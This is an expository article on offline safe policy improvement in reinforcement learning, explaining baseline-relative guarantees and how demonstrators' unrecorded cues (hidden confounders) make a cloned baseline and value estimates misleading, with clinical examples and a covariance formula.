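# Safe Policy Improvement When Demonstrators Act on Information the Logs Do Not Record

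## Learning from pooled demonstrations and the guarantee of doing no worse

Offline safe policy improvement is a branch of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm uses a fixed set of records of past decisions and their results to compute a new decision rule, with a statistical guarantee that the new rule does no worse than an existing one, the baseline. The approach suits settings such as intensive care, where trying new decisions on people is dangerous but years of records exist. Those records usually cover decisions by many people, and the baseline is then often an average of what they did. The proofs behind the guarantee assume that none of these people acted on information missing from the records, though some may have.

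### States, actions and values

At each step, a decision-maker faces a *state* s, such as a patient's vital signs, and takes an *action* a, such as giving a certain dose. The decision-maker then receives a *reward*, a number that is higher for better results, and enters a new state. In the treatment problems in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), the reward rises with good outcomes, such as laboratory results within the target range, and falls with bad ones, such as death. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s).

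A *trajectory* is one complete run of states, actions and rewards, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Most work gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The *value* of a policy is the average return when every action follows that policy. The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

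*Logged data* are stored trajectories, and a *demonstrator* is a person or system whose decisions they contain. The *behaviour policy*, b(a | s), is the probability that the demonstrators who produced the data take action a in state s. If a computer program made the decisions, an analyst can read these probabilities off the program. If people made them, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) divide the number of times action a occurs in state s in the logs by the number of times state s occurs. If a state occurs 120 times and the demonstrators gave a drug in 30 of them, the estimate is 0.25. Counting does not work when states consist of continuous measurements that never repeat exactly. The analyst can instead train a logistic model or a neural network to predict the logged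 action from the logged state, and use its predicted probabilities as the policy.

Either procedure, applied to all demonstrators' records at once, yields the *pooled clone*, a policy that reproduces their combined action frequencies in each logged state. It may not match the behaviour of any single demonstrator. If half the doctors on a ward always give the drug and half never do, the clone gives it to a random half of the patients. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2019) mentions that individual care providers may depart substantially from the average of the data. The pooled clone is still often used to represent "current practice". Nambiar and colleagues equate the behaviour policy with the standard of care, but warn that it may not be optimal or fully within safety guidelines.

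### What the guarantee promises

Recent papers, among them Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, state the aim in nearly the same form:

Probability that [ value of new policy ≥ value of baseline − ζ ] is at least 1 − δ.

The user chooses δ, the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails, often 0.05. The slack ζ is how far the new policy may fall short of the baseline, so "no worse" means "at most ζ worse". Safety is relative to the baseline, so if one patient in ten dies under the baseline, a policy with the same death rate counts as safe. Two families of algorithms provide this guarantee, and they differ in how they handle sparse data.

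### A lower bound on the new policy's value

The first family starts from *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating from logs what a policy other than the one that produced them would achieve. The standard tool is importance weighting. Each logged return counts for more if the new policy would have been likelier to take the logged actions, and for less if it would have been less likely to:

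estimated value of π = average over trajectories of [ return × product over steps of π(a | s) / b(a | s) ]

Suppose that operators in one state slowed a conveyor belt in 20 of 100 records, with average return 0.9, and left it at full speed in the other 80, with average return 0.5. For a candidate policy that slows the belt 60% of the time:

- Weights: 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for the slowed records, and 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for the rest.
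- Estimate: 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74, against a logged average of 0.58.

An estimate of 0.74 from 100 records could be high by chance. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) therefore computes a lower bound that the true value exceeds with probability 1 − δ, and releases the new policy only if this bound reaches a set minimum, typically the estimated performance of the existing policy. The method uses a fifth of the trajectories to search for a promising candidate and tests that one candidate on the rest, because a search that tests many policies on the same data will eventually find one that passes by chance. Even with two candidates, the error rate can reach 2δ. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the existing policy stays in use.

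*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) tested three ways of computing the bound. A concentration inequality needs no extra assumptions but requires a lot of data. On a standard test problem, driving an underpowered car up a hill, it produced improvements from 900 trajectories. A t-test and a bootstrap (resampling the data to see how much the average moves) needed fewer, but they rely on approximations that can let the error rate exceed δ. In the experiments, the error rate stayed below 0.6%, with δ set at 5%. The risk accumulates when an organisation repeats the process. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad release over k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ, so ten rounds at δ = 0.05 could carry a risk of up to one half.

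Thomas and colleagues label each trajectory with the policy that generated it, so the denominator of its importance weight uses that demonstrator's own action probabilities. An analyst who has only a policy cloned from the pooled data cannot do this. The weight is also the product of the ratios at every step. A ratio of 3 at each of ten steps gives a weight of 59,049, and one trajectory can then dominate the estimate.

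### Falling back on the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) avoids long products of weights by building a model of the environment. The model's transition probabilities are the frequencies with which each action in each state led to each next state in the logs. An algorithm that simply optimises within this model does badly, because some actions occur only once or twice in the logs and a lucky result makes them look excellent. Baseline bootstrapping prevents this by requiring the new policy to copy the baseline's probability exactly for every state-action pair with fewer than a threshold number N of records. The remaining probability in each state goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value in the model. If the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and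 0.2, and only the third has fewer than N records, the new policy keeps the 0.2 and puts 0.8 on the better of the first two. The algorithm then re-evaluates the policy and repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

The accompanying theorem gives a slack ζ that shrinks with the square root of N and with the improvement that the model predicts. As a practical promise it is very weak. Laroche and colleagues also state how many records of every pair would make unrestricted optimisation safe:

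N = 8 V² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) × ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ)

where V is the largest possible return and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Their first test problem is a grid of 25 cells with four actions, a maximum return of 1 and γ = 0.95. A slack of 0.1 at δ = 0.05 then requires about 8.2 million records of each of the 100 pairs. The experiments themselves used thresholds such as 10 or 20. Engelen and colleagues describe this as general practice: researchers set the threshold by hand because the theoretically required samples are out of reach. The case for the method's safety therefore rests largely on simulation, and there it is good. Over 100,000 repetitions per setting, each with a fresh dataset, bootstrapped policies mostly held the baseline's level even in the worst 1% of runs, where ordinary optimisation sometimes failed badly.

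Laroche and colleagues assume that the baseline is known. Simão and colleagues replace it with the estimate obtained by counting, and prove that the guarantee against the *true* baseline still holds with a larger slack. The extra term falls with the square root of the number of trajectories, and no choice of threshold can reduce it. In their simulated helicopter task, the true behaviour policy scored 2.27 on average, while a neural-network clone of it scored 1.47 when trained on 3,000 logged steps and 1.88 when trained on 10,000. Bootstrapping on the clone beat the true policy in 58% of runs with the smaller dataset and 97% with the larger, compared with 93% and 99% when the algorithm was given the true policy. The simulated pilot had no information that the logs lacked, so the clone's lower scores came from limited data and imperfect fitting.

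### Keeping a cost under a limit

A single reward can hide a bad trade-off, such as better average survival with more severe side effects. The constrained form of the problem treats harms separately. It maximises expected return while keeping the expected value of each harm, such as the rate of dangerously low blood sugar, under a stated limit.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends both families of algorithms in this direction. Its main version requires the new policy to match the baseline on every reward and cost separately, but the paper also shows how to handle a fixed limit. Suppose the baseline's harm rate is 5%, the model predicts that the new policy lowers it by one percentage point, and the error term is two points. The method can then guarantee a harm rate of at most 6%. This satisfies a limit of 7%, but with a limit of 5% the algorithm reports that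 it has no solution, even though the baseline itself meets that limit.

Satija and colleagues tested the main version on the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The baseline was the clinicians' pooled behaviour, and a second objective penalised treatments that the clinicians had hardly ever used in the same state. Optimising survival alone gave a policy with an estimated survival score of 97.7 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for the clinicians. A score that high reflects the estimator more than the quality of the treatment. The policy also recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in 562 of the 722 states where clinicians most often gave none. With the constraints in place and the same preference for survival, the score was 66.1, and the policy used slightly fewer rare treatments than the clinicians did. Satija and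 colleagues caution that the data may contain unobserved confounders, and they present the constraints as protection against small samples. The constraints would not rule out a treatment that is common in the logs and looks good there because of an unobserved confounder.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that baseline bootstrapping assumes that the baseline is safe. They add a *shield*, which removes actions before the optimisation starts. They compute a range for each transition probability from the logs, and allow an action only if the worst-case probability of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one, within those ranges, stays above a threshold. This requirement is absolute, so it does not loosen if the baseline performed poorly. The ranges still come from counts of logged transitions,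 so the shield depends on those counts reflecting the actual transition probabilities.

### Overlap and no hidden confounding

Everything so far depends on two conditions on the data. The first, *overlap*, requires that any action the new policy might take in a state had some chance of occurring there under the behaviour policy. If no operator ever slowed the belt, there are no records of that action to reweight. Analysts can at least look for this problem in the logs, and the algorithms tend to err on the side of caution when it occurs. Importance weighting underestimates the new policy, because returns in Thomas and colleagues' scheme are never negative and the missing actions contribute nothing. Bootstrapping copies the baseline's probability for those actions, which is zero. This caution limits improvement. Steier (2025) writes in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*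 that consistent improvement is impossible without coverage of the states that matter, unless one adds further assumptions.

The other condition, *no hidden confounding*, is also called ignorability. In a diagram of one decision, arrows run from the logged state to the action and the outcome, and from the action to the outcome. An unlogged variable with an arrow only to the outcome is noise that no demonstrator reacted to, and one with an arrow only to the action is a habit or a coin toss. Neither violates the condition. An unlogged variable with arrows to both is a *hidden confounder*, and it links action and outcome in a way that has nothing to do with what the action causes. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives an example in which doctors prescribe a drug only to patients with a certain enzyme, the drug causes weight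 gain only in those patients, and the logs omit the enzyme test.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, write the condition as an equation. Let Y(a) be the outcome that a person would have under action a. Then there is no hidden confounding if

probability of action a given s and Y(a) = probability of action a given s.

In other words, once the logged state is known, the demonstrators' choice of action gives no further information about how that action would turn out. A randomised experiment makes this true by design. Kallus and Zhou stress that it cannot be verified from ordinary records, because each record shows only the outcome of the action taken.

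The condition does not require the logs to contain everything relevant. Thomas and colleagues point out that their method also applies in environments with unobserved states, provided the policies act only on the logged observations. The guarantee can fail when a demonstrator uses a *hidden cue*, information that the logs do not contain, and the cue also bears on the outcome.

The parameters δ and ζ account for sampling error, the difference between a finite log and an endless one from the same source, but not for information that demonstrators used and the log omits. Laroche and colleagues say explicitly that they address safety only with respect to uncertainty about estimated parameters. As records accumulate, the estimated effect of an action converges to the average outcome in the cases where demonstrators chose it. A new policy based only on the logged state will also take the action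 in other cases, where the outcome may differ. Kallus and Zhou note that more data does not remove the resulting doubt; a larger log only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Their example is hormone therapy after menopause. The observational arm of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%, but the parallel randomised trial had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease had risen.

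Simão and colleagues' proof for a baseline estimated from pooled records treats that baseline as a policy that could itself have generated the logs. This step fails when demonstrators act on hidden cues that affect outcomes, because no policy based on the logged states alone could have generated those logs. The estimated baseline takes each action as often as the demonstrators did, but for different patients, so its value need not equal the average return in the logs.

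## What demonstrators know that the logs leave out, and how to test for it

Hidden cues distort an estimate of a policy's value only if they influence both the action and the outcome. The conveyor-belt example shows why.

### Which hidden cues distort an estimate

In the earlier example, operators slowed a conveyor belt in 20 of 100 records. If a return of 1 means the goods arrived intact and on time, and 0 means they did not, the slowed runs succeeded 90% of the time and the full-speed runs 50%. Importance weighting gave an estimated value of 0.74 for a policy that slows the belt in 60% of runs, compared with a logged average of 0.58. Whether that estimate is right depends on why the operators slowed the belt.

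Demonstrators may be acting out of habit. If one shift in five always runs the belt slowly, whatever is on it, the cue (which shift is working) affects only the action. That shift handles the same mix of goods as the others, so slowing would also succeed in 90% of the remaining runs, and the estimate of 0.74 is correct apart from chance. Similarly, when a hospital runs out of a drug, fewer patients receive it, but which patients miss out does not depend on how ill they are.

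A crack that nobody can see inside a crate affects the outcome but not the demonstrator's choice of speed. Cracked crates are therefore as common in slowed runs as in fast ones, so the average outcome for each action stays correct.

The estimate goes wrong if the operators could see what was on the belt, the logs did not record it, and they slowed the belt only for glassware:

| Goods | Share of runs | Success rate when slowed | Success rate at full speed |
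|---|---|---|---|
| Glassware | 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Boxes | 80% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The logs look the same as before, with 20 slowed runs at a success rate of 0.9 and 80 fast runs at 0.5. But a policy without access to the cue would slow the belt for some boxes and leave some glassware at full speed. Slowing every run would give a success rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, and slowing none would give 0.42. The policy that slows 60% of runs would therefore have a success rate of about 0.47. Its estimated rate is still 0.74, so an algorithm could release it as an improvement on the operators' 0.58 even though it is worse.

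Two cues that are harmless on their own can also cause confounding when they are correlated. If a drug tends to run out in winter, when patients are sicker, and the logs omit the date, low stock is associated with both less treatment and worse outcomes. But a cue can stop being a confounder if the logs contain enough other information to account for its link with the outcome.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones filming a highway. They record the positions and speeds of cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see and reacts to. In a small model with made-up numbers, the driver always earns a reward of 1, while a clone of the driver earns 0.5 on average. The paper also proves that the clone achieves the driver's average reward if the light influences only the driver's acceleration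 and does not directly affect the reward.

### Evidence from hospitals and clinics

Sepsis care is a plausible case of a hidden confounder. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, report that emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so their other illnesses often go unrecorded. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded factors often affect both the first decision about antibiotics and whether the patient survives. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. Late treatment then looks more harmful in the logs than it is, because the patients who got it late were already sicker. This can happen even if the doctor doesn't know about the heart failure, as long as it changes what the doctor sees. The account relies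 partly on one physician's private communication and does not estimate the size of the effect.

To measure such an effect, researchers have to record a cue that the logs normally omit. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) did this for 3,890 children with acute illnesses in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any further tests, the doctor noted whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. The history and examination suggested nothing serious in 3,369 children, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had reported a gut feeling about two of those six (33%) and about 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5,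 which is large for a diagnostic sign, but it is based on only two children and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

The strongest trigger of a gut feeling, apart from a rare history of convulsions, was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones. A doctor may hear this concern and never enter it in a database. Even with a long list of symptoms and signs, Van den Bruel and colleagues' models explained only about a third of the variation in gut feeling. They also acknowledge a possible bias, because doctors referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and extra testing in hospital may have led to some of the admissions.

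In a larger study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections at general practices in England. Clinicians who felt that something was wrong were more likely to prescribe antibiotics and to refer the child to hospital. But after adjustment for other recorded factors, gut feeling did not predict hospital admission or a return visit with worsening symptoms. These results suggest that gut feeling is a cue that affects only the action.

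That conclusion depends on how much the researchers recorded. They tested 61 variables as possible sources of gut feeling, including pallor, low energy and crackling sounds in the chest. In a database with only age and temperature, the same gut feeling could still be a confounder. The null result may also reflect the small number of children admitted to hospital (78), or treatment prompted by a gut feeling may have prevented the deterioration that the feeling would otherwise have predicted. English clinicians reported the feeling for 20% of children, compared with about 3% in Flanders, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019) also reports limited predictive value for serious bacterial infections, particularly when the feeling came from junior doctors. A sense of reassurance did predict that a child had no such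 infection.

The evidence on nurses comes from much closer observation of each patient. For *The fifth vital sign*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four hospital units to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever their worry changed. The medical record did not include these scores. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the likelihood ratio for a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours was 17.8 after a score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 after a score of 4. Reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed 77% of the 492 deteriorations that nurses had identified.

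Nurses also acted on their worry, calling a doctor or other provider in 93% of cases when their score rose to 2 during a shift and in 98% when it rose to 4. This is the pattern of a hidden confounder, but it also makes the likelihood ratios harder to interpret, because transfer to intensive care is itself a decision that the nurse's call may have helped bring about. The ratios also don't separate worry from the vital signs that nurses could see. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015), a systematic review, found that nurses frequently describe worry before vital signs change, but all the studies it reviewed were retrospective.

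A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that nurses' observations matter. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested software that infers nurses' concern from their record-keeping. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the software uses signs of closer surveillance, such as how often and when nurses assess a patient, and shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red risk score. Subtle cues can prompt the nurses' concern, such as a change in pallor, a slight change in mental state, or blood pressure that recovers slowly after a nurse turns the patient.

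The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the score or to continue as usual. Across 60,893 hospital stays, 181 patients died in the group with the score and 265 in the somewhat smaller group without it, a 35.6% lower risk of death after adjustment. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, which may mean that teams acted sooner. Because the trial compared the score with usual care, it cannot separate the value of nurses' concern from the value of an extra alert. The result also suggests that time stamps and notes reflect some of what nurses know, which a log of only vital signs and doses would lose.

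### Swapping decisions between matched cases

These studies needed someone to record the cue. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that works without it. It needs only the logged features, the human decisions and the outcomes, and it treats each decision as a forecast. If a doctor admits a patient, for example, the test counts this as a prediction that the patient will need hospital care. The procedure has four steps:

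1. Pair cases whose logged features are identical or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the real data, meaning the decisions that did not match the outcome.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two decisions but leave the outcomes in place. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and work out how often the shuffled data have fewer errors than the real data, settling ties at random.

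If the decisions carry no information about the outcome beyond the logged features, swapping the decisions of two matched patients should make no difference, and the real data should look like one more shuffled copy. If almost every shuffled copy has more errors than the real data, the decision-makers could tell apart patients who look the same in the logs. The share found in step 4 is effectively the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this good by luck alone.

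Most pairs do not affect the result, because a swap changes the error count only if the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes. In those pairs, swapping adds two errors if the doctor admitted the patient who needed it and removes two if the doctor admitted the other one. The test is therefore whether the first kind of pair outnumbers the second by more than coin tosses would produce.

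Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who arrived at three emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that includes blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The decision was whether to admit the patient. The outcome was whether the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. In 1,000 pairs with identical values on all nine inputs, 42 swaps added errors and only 2 removed them. The p-value was below 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 shuffled datasets can give.

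The doctors therefore had information about the outcome that the nine features did not contain. Alur and colleagues suggest that this may include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. The information may have been elsewhere in the hospital's records, and adding more fields to the features might change the test result. A researcher who runs the test on a log should therefore use every field that the new policy will have.

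The result also does not mean that the doctors decided well. They admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions matched the outcome only 55% of the time. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and missed only slightly more of the patients who needed care. Someone can have useful information and still use it badly, or give too little weight to the information in the logs.

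The p-value is also a poor guide to how far off a value estimate would be. With enough records, even a weak cue produces a very small p-value. The size of the bias depends on how much the cue changes the result of each action and how far the new policy departs from what demonstrators did, and the test measures neither. Analysts have to judge separately how strong a hidden influence to allow for.

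The test can come out negative because there are too few usable pairs. If a decision is rare, swapping matters in only a few pairs, and if the records are detailed, few pairs match closely. Allowing looser matches adds pairs and therefore power, but the two decisions in a loosely matched pair may differ because of the logged features, which can produce a false positive.

### When the decision changes the outcome

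The test has a more basic problem for most logs used in policy improvement, because Alur and colleagues do not consider decisions that affect the outcome, as treatments are meant to. If doctors assign an effective drug by coin toss, treated patients will do better than untreated patients with identical records. Swapping their treatment decisions will break the link between treatment and outcome, so the test will give a positive result even though no doctor used information missing from the records.

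In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to decisions of this kind. They prove that a positive result means the action changes the outcome for some people, the decision-maker used information from outside the data, or both. The test cannot distinguish between these cases.

Schechtman and colleagues examined 3,507 meetings between advisers and 424 students at Georgia State University, matched students on their records at enrolment, and tested 20 kinds of advice. Five predicted grades or continued enrolment beyond what those records could explain. Three of the five were associated with lower grades, including advice about problems with progress towards a degree. The advice may have harmed students, or advisers may have given it to students whose troubles were not recorded in the university's data. The advisers' written comments showed that they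 often took account of personal circumstances and money problems, which supports the second explanation.

Another of the five, recommending a class schedule, was associated with staying enrolled. Students who already plan to return may be the ones who ask for a schedule. Schechtman and colleagues call this nuisance confounding, because it involves no special insight by the adviser. The distinction does not matter for a value estimate. If a student's request prompts the recommendation and also signals an intention to stay, the request is a hidden confounder, and recommending schedules to everyone would keep fewer students enrolled than the logs suggest.

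### Why logs alone cannot rule out hidden confounding

The records in the earlier conveyor belt example have two possible explanations. In one, a shift slows the belt out of habit, and slowing any run would succeed 90% of the time. In the other, operators slow the belt for glassware, and slowing every run would succeed 50% of the time. Both would produce the same records, so no calculation on the logs can distinguish them, however long the logs are.

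The gap comes from q, the success rate that slowing would have had in the 80 runs that went at full speed. Slowing every run has the value 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × q. Nobody slowed those 80 runs, so the logs contain no information about q. Assuming no hidden confounding means assuming that q is 0.9, the same as in the slowed runs, but with glassware on the belt, q is 0.4.

Other logs of past decisions have the same gap. Schechtman and colleagues prove a related result by building two causal models that produce the same actions and outcomes with the same frequencies, even though the decision-maker uses private information to choose who will benefit in only one of them. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the value of a new policy cannot be determined from the data without some limit on the influence of hidden confounders.

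Alur and colleagues' test can detect private information because it adds the assumption that admitting a patient does not change whether the patient needs urgent care. The recorded outcome is then the same as the outcome under the other decision. This is a reasonable approximation in the emergency departments they studied, because a different specialist usually decided later whether a patient needed a procedure. It would not be reasonable for a log of drug doses. Comparing demonstrators who handle similar cases can also expose a hidden cue, but only with an assumption about how cases reach each demonstrator.

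## Why the copied baseline is not worth what the logs show

A promise to do no worse than "current practice" can refer to either of two baselines. The *informed demonstrators* are the people in the logs, who could use cues that the logs do not record. The *pooled clone* copies their action frequencies without seeing those cues. The two baselines have the same value if the demonstrators used no hidden confounder. Otherwise, their values can be far apart, and the logs show only the demonstrators' value.

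### What the logs measure

The value of the informed demonstrators is the mean logged return. Estimating it requires no assumption about confounding, because the logs are a sample of what happens when these people make the decisions. In *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability*, Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024) use this mean as their baseline and look for a policy whose worst-case value exceeds it. Apart from sampling error, the mean is a sound forecast as long as future cases resemble the logged ones and the same people keep deciding in the same way.

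The clone's value is hard to estimate, even though the clone itself is easy to build. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, proves that counting actions in each logged state gives an unbiased estimate of how often the demonstrators take them, even if the demonstrators respond to a hidden cue that is drawn anew at each step. But he shows that the logs do not determine what a policy without the cue would achieve. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) says this problem arises because the historical agent may have used the confounder, while the new policy has only the recorded context.

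The right baseline depends on what the new policy will replace. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) considers replacing human decisions about pre-trial release or medical tests with a rule based on predicted risk. The human decisions depend on both recorded and unrecorded information, so the new rule has to beat the informed demonstrators. The clone is the right comparison only if an automated copy of the demonstrators is already making the decisions.

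### A treatment with one hidden cue

Suppose the doctors on one ward decide whether to give a drug to patients whose logged states are identical. At the bedside, the doctors also see a cue u that the logs omit. The cue equals 1 for half the patients and 0 for the other half.

| | u = 1 | u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with treatment | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Survival without treatment | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability that the doctors treat | 0.75 | 0.25 |

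The drug helps patients with u = 1 and harms those with u = 0. The doctors make the better choice three times out of four.

In an example with 400 patients, 200 have u = 1 and 200 have u = 0. Among those with u = 1, the doctors treat 150, of whom 135 survive, and leave 50 untreated, of whom 25 survive. Among those with u = 0, they treat 50, of whom 30 survive, and leave 150 untreated, of whom 135 survive. In total, 325 patients survive, a rate of 0.8125.

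The logs do not distinguish the two kinds of patient. They show 200 treated patients with a survival rate of 0.825 and 200 untreated patients with a rate of 0.80. The clone therefore treats every patient with probability 0.5, regardless of u. It treats 100 patients of each kind, and 90 + 50 + 60 + 90 = 290 of the 400 survive, a rate of 0.725.

| Policy | Survival estimated from the logs | Actual survival |
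|---|---|---|
| Informed doctors | 0.8125 | 0.8125 |
| Pooled clone | 0.8125 | 0.725 |
| Treat everyone | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| Treat no one | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Importance weighting cannot detect the clone's loss, because the clone is the estimated behaviour policy. Every weight is therefore 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and the estimate is the logged mean of 0.8125. The estimate for any clone evaluated this way equals the logged mean, however strong the hidden cue. A model fitted to the logs also gives 0.8125, because it predicts a survival rate of 0.825 for the treated half and 0.80 for the rest.

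The usual check on importance weights does not detect the hidden confounder either. The weights should average 1, and a different average is a sign that the recorded action probabilities are wrong. But Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that weights built from counted action frequencies have an expected average of 1 for any new policy, with or without a hidden confounder. For the policy that treats everyone, half the records have weight 2 and half have weight 0, so the average is 1, but the estimate is still 0.075 too high.

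As in the conveyor belt example, a ward with no hidden cue could also have produced the same records, and in that ward the clone would be worth 0.8125.

### The gap as a covariance

The difference between the two baselines has a simple formula. For patients in logged state s, let b(a | s, u) be the probability that the demonstrators take action a when the cue is u, and let r(s, a, u) be the expected reward of that action. The informed demonstrators match actions to cues, so their value is an average of products:

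informed value = average over u of [ sum over actions of b(a | s, u) × r(s, a, u) ]

The clone uses the average probability of each action. Since its choice is unrelated to u, each action earns its average reward over all the cases:

clone value = sum over actions of [ average of b(a | s, u) over u ] × [ average of r(s, a, u) over u ]

The average of a product minus the product of the averages is a covariance. It is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

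informed value − clone value = sum over actions of Cov( b(a | s, u), r(s, a, u) ),

with each covariance taken over the values of u. If there are several logged states, the overall gap is the average of these differences, weighted by how common each state is.

On the ward, the probability of treatment is 0.25 above or below its mean of 0.5, and survival with treatment is 0.15 above or below its mean of 0.75. Both are high when u = 1, so their covariance is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The probability of no treatment also varies by 0.25 around its mean, and survival without treatment varies by 0.20. Both are high when u = 0, so their covariance is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The two covariances sum to 0.0875, which is the difference between the survival rate in the logs, 0.8125, and the survival rate under the copied baseline, 0.725.

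With two actions, the sum reduces to the covariance between the probability of treatment and the effect of treatment. Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, use this covariance to judge rules that assign treatment according to recorded characteristics. They compare each rule with one that treats the same proportion of people at random, as the clone does within a logged state. On the ward, the drug changes survival by +0.4 when u = 1 and by −0.3 when u = 0. These effects lie 0.35 above and below their mean, so the covariance is again 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875. Li and Imai can estimate the covariance because they have data from a randomised experiment, but it cannot be estimated from the ward's logs.

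A cue that affects only the action or only the outcome makes every covariance zero, so the clone performs as well as the demonstrators. The gap can also be zero when the cue affects both and is therefore a hidden confounder. Suppose that survival without treatment were 0.8 when u = 1 and 0.5 when u = 0, with everything else unchanged. The cue would then show how ill a patient is, while the drug would add 0.1 to everyone's chance of survival. The two covariances would be 0.0375 and −0.0375, and the doctors and the clone would both achieve a survival rate of 0.70. The drug's effect would still look larger in the logs than it is, with survival of 0.825 among treated patients and 0.575 among untreated ones. So a copy of the doctors loses value only if the cue tells them who will benefit from treatment, not just who is sicker.

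The gap widens if the doctors use the cue better. If they treated every patient with u = 1 and nobody else, survival would rise to 0.9. They would still treat half the patients, so their clone would be the same as before, and survival under the clone would still be 0.725.

The covariance is also the same whether or not the demonstrators know they are responding to u. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates confounders that guide the expert from those the expert cannot see either. Both kinds can make the logs misleading, but demonstrators could be asked to record only the first.

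Knowing the clone's true value would not remove the loss. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrator copies a hidden coin toss and earns 1 whenever a recorded intermediate step, which follows from the action, matches the toss. The demonstrator always earns 1. Here the recorded step lets an analyst work out from the logs that the clone earns only 0.5 on average, but every other policy that cannot see the toss earns the same.

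### An apparent improvement that is a loss

In the ward's logs, treated patients survive slightly more often than untreated ones, so an algorithm that looks for improvement will favour treating everyone. The estimated survival rate of this policy is 0.825, which is 0.0125 above the doctors' 0.8125. Its actual rate is 0.75, so 300 of every 400 patients would survive, compared with 325 under the doctors.

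Treating everyone is still better than the clone, whose survival rate is 0.725. A guarantee of improvement would therefore hold against the pooled clone but fail against the doctors. An analyst with only the logs cannot see the difference, because both baselines appear to be worth 0.8125.

A small log may prevent the mistake by accident. Suppose the algorithm releases the new policy only if a t-test at δ = 0.05 puts its value above a fixed threshold of 0.8125. With a few hundred records, the margin of error far exceeds 0.0125, so the algorithm will probably keep the doctors' policy. With about 17,000 test records, the harmful policy has an even chance of passing, and with ten times as many, it almost certainly will.

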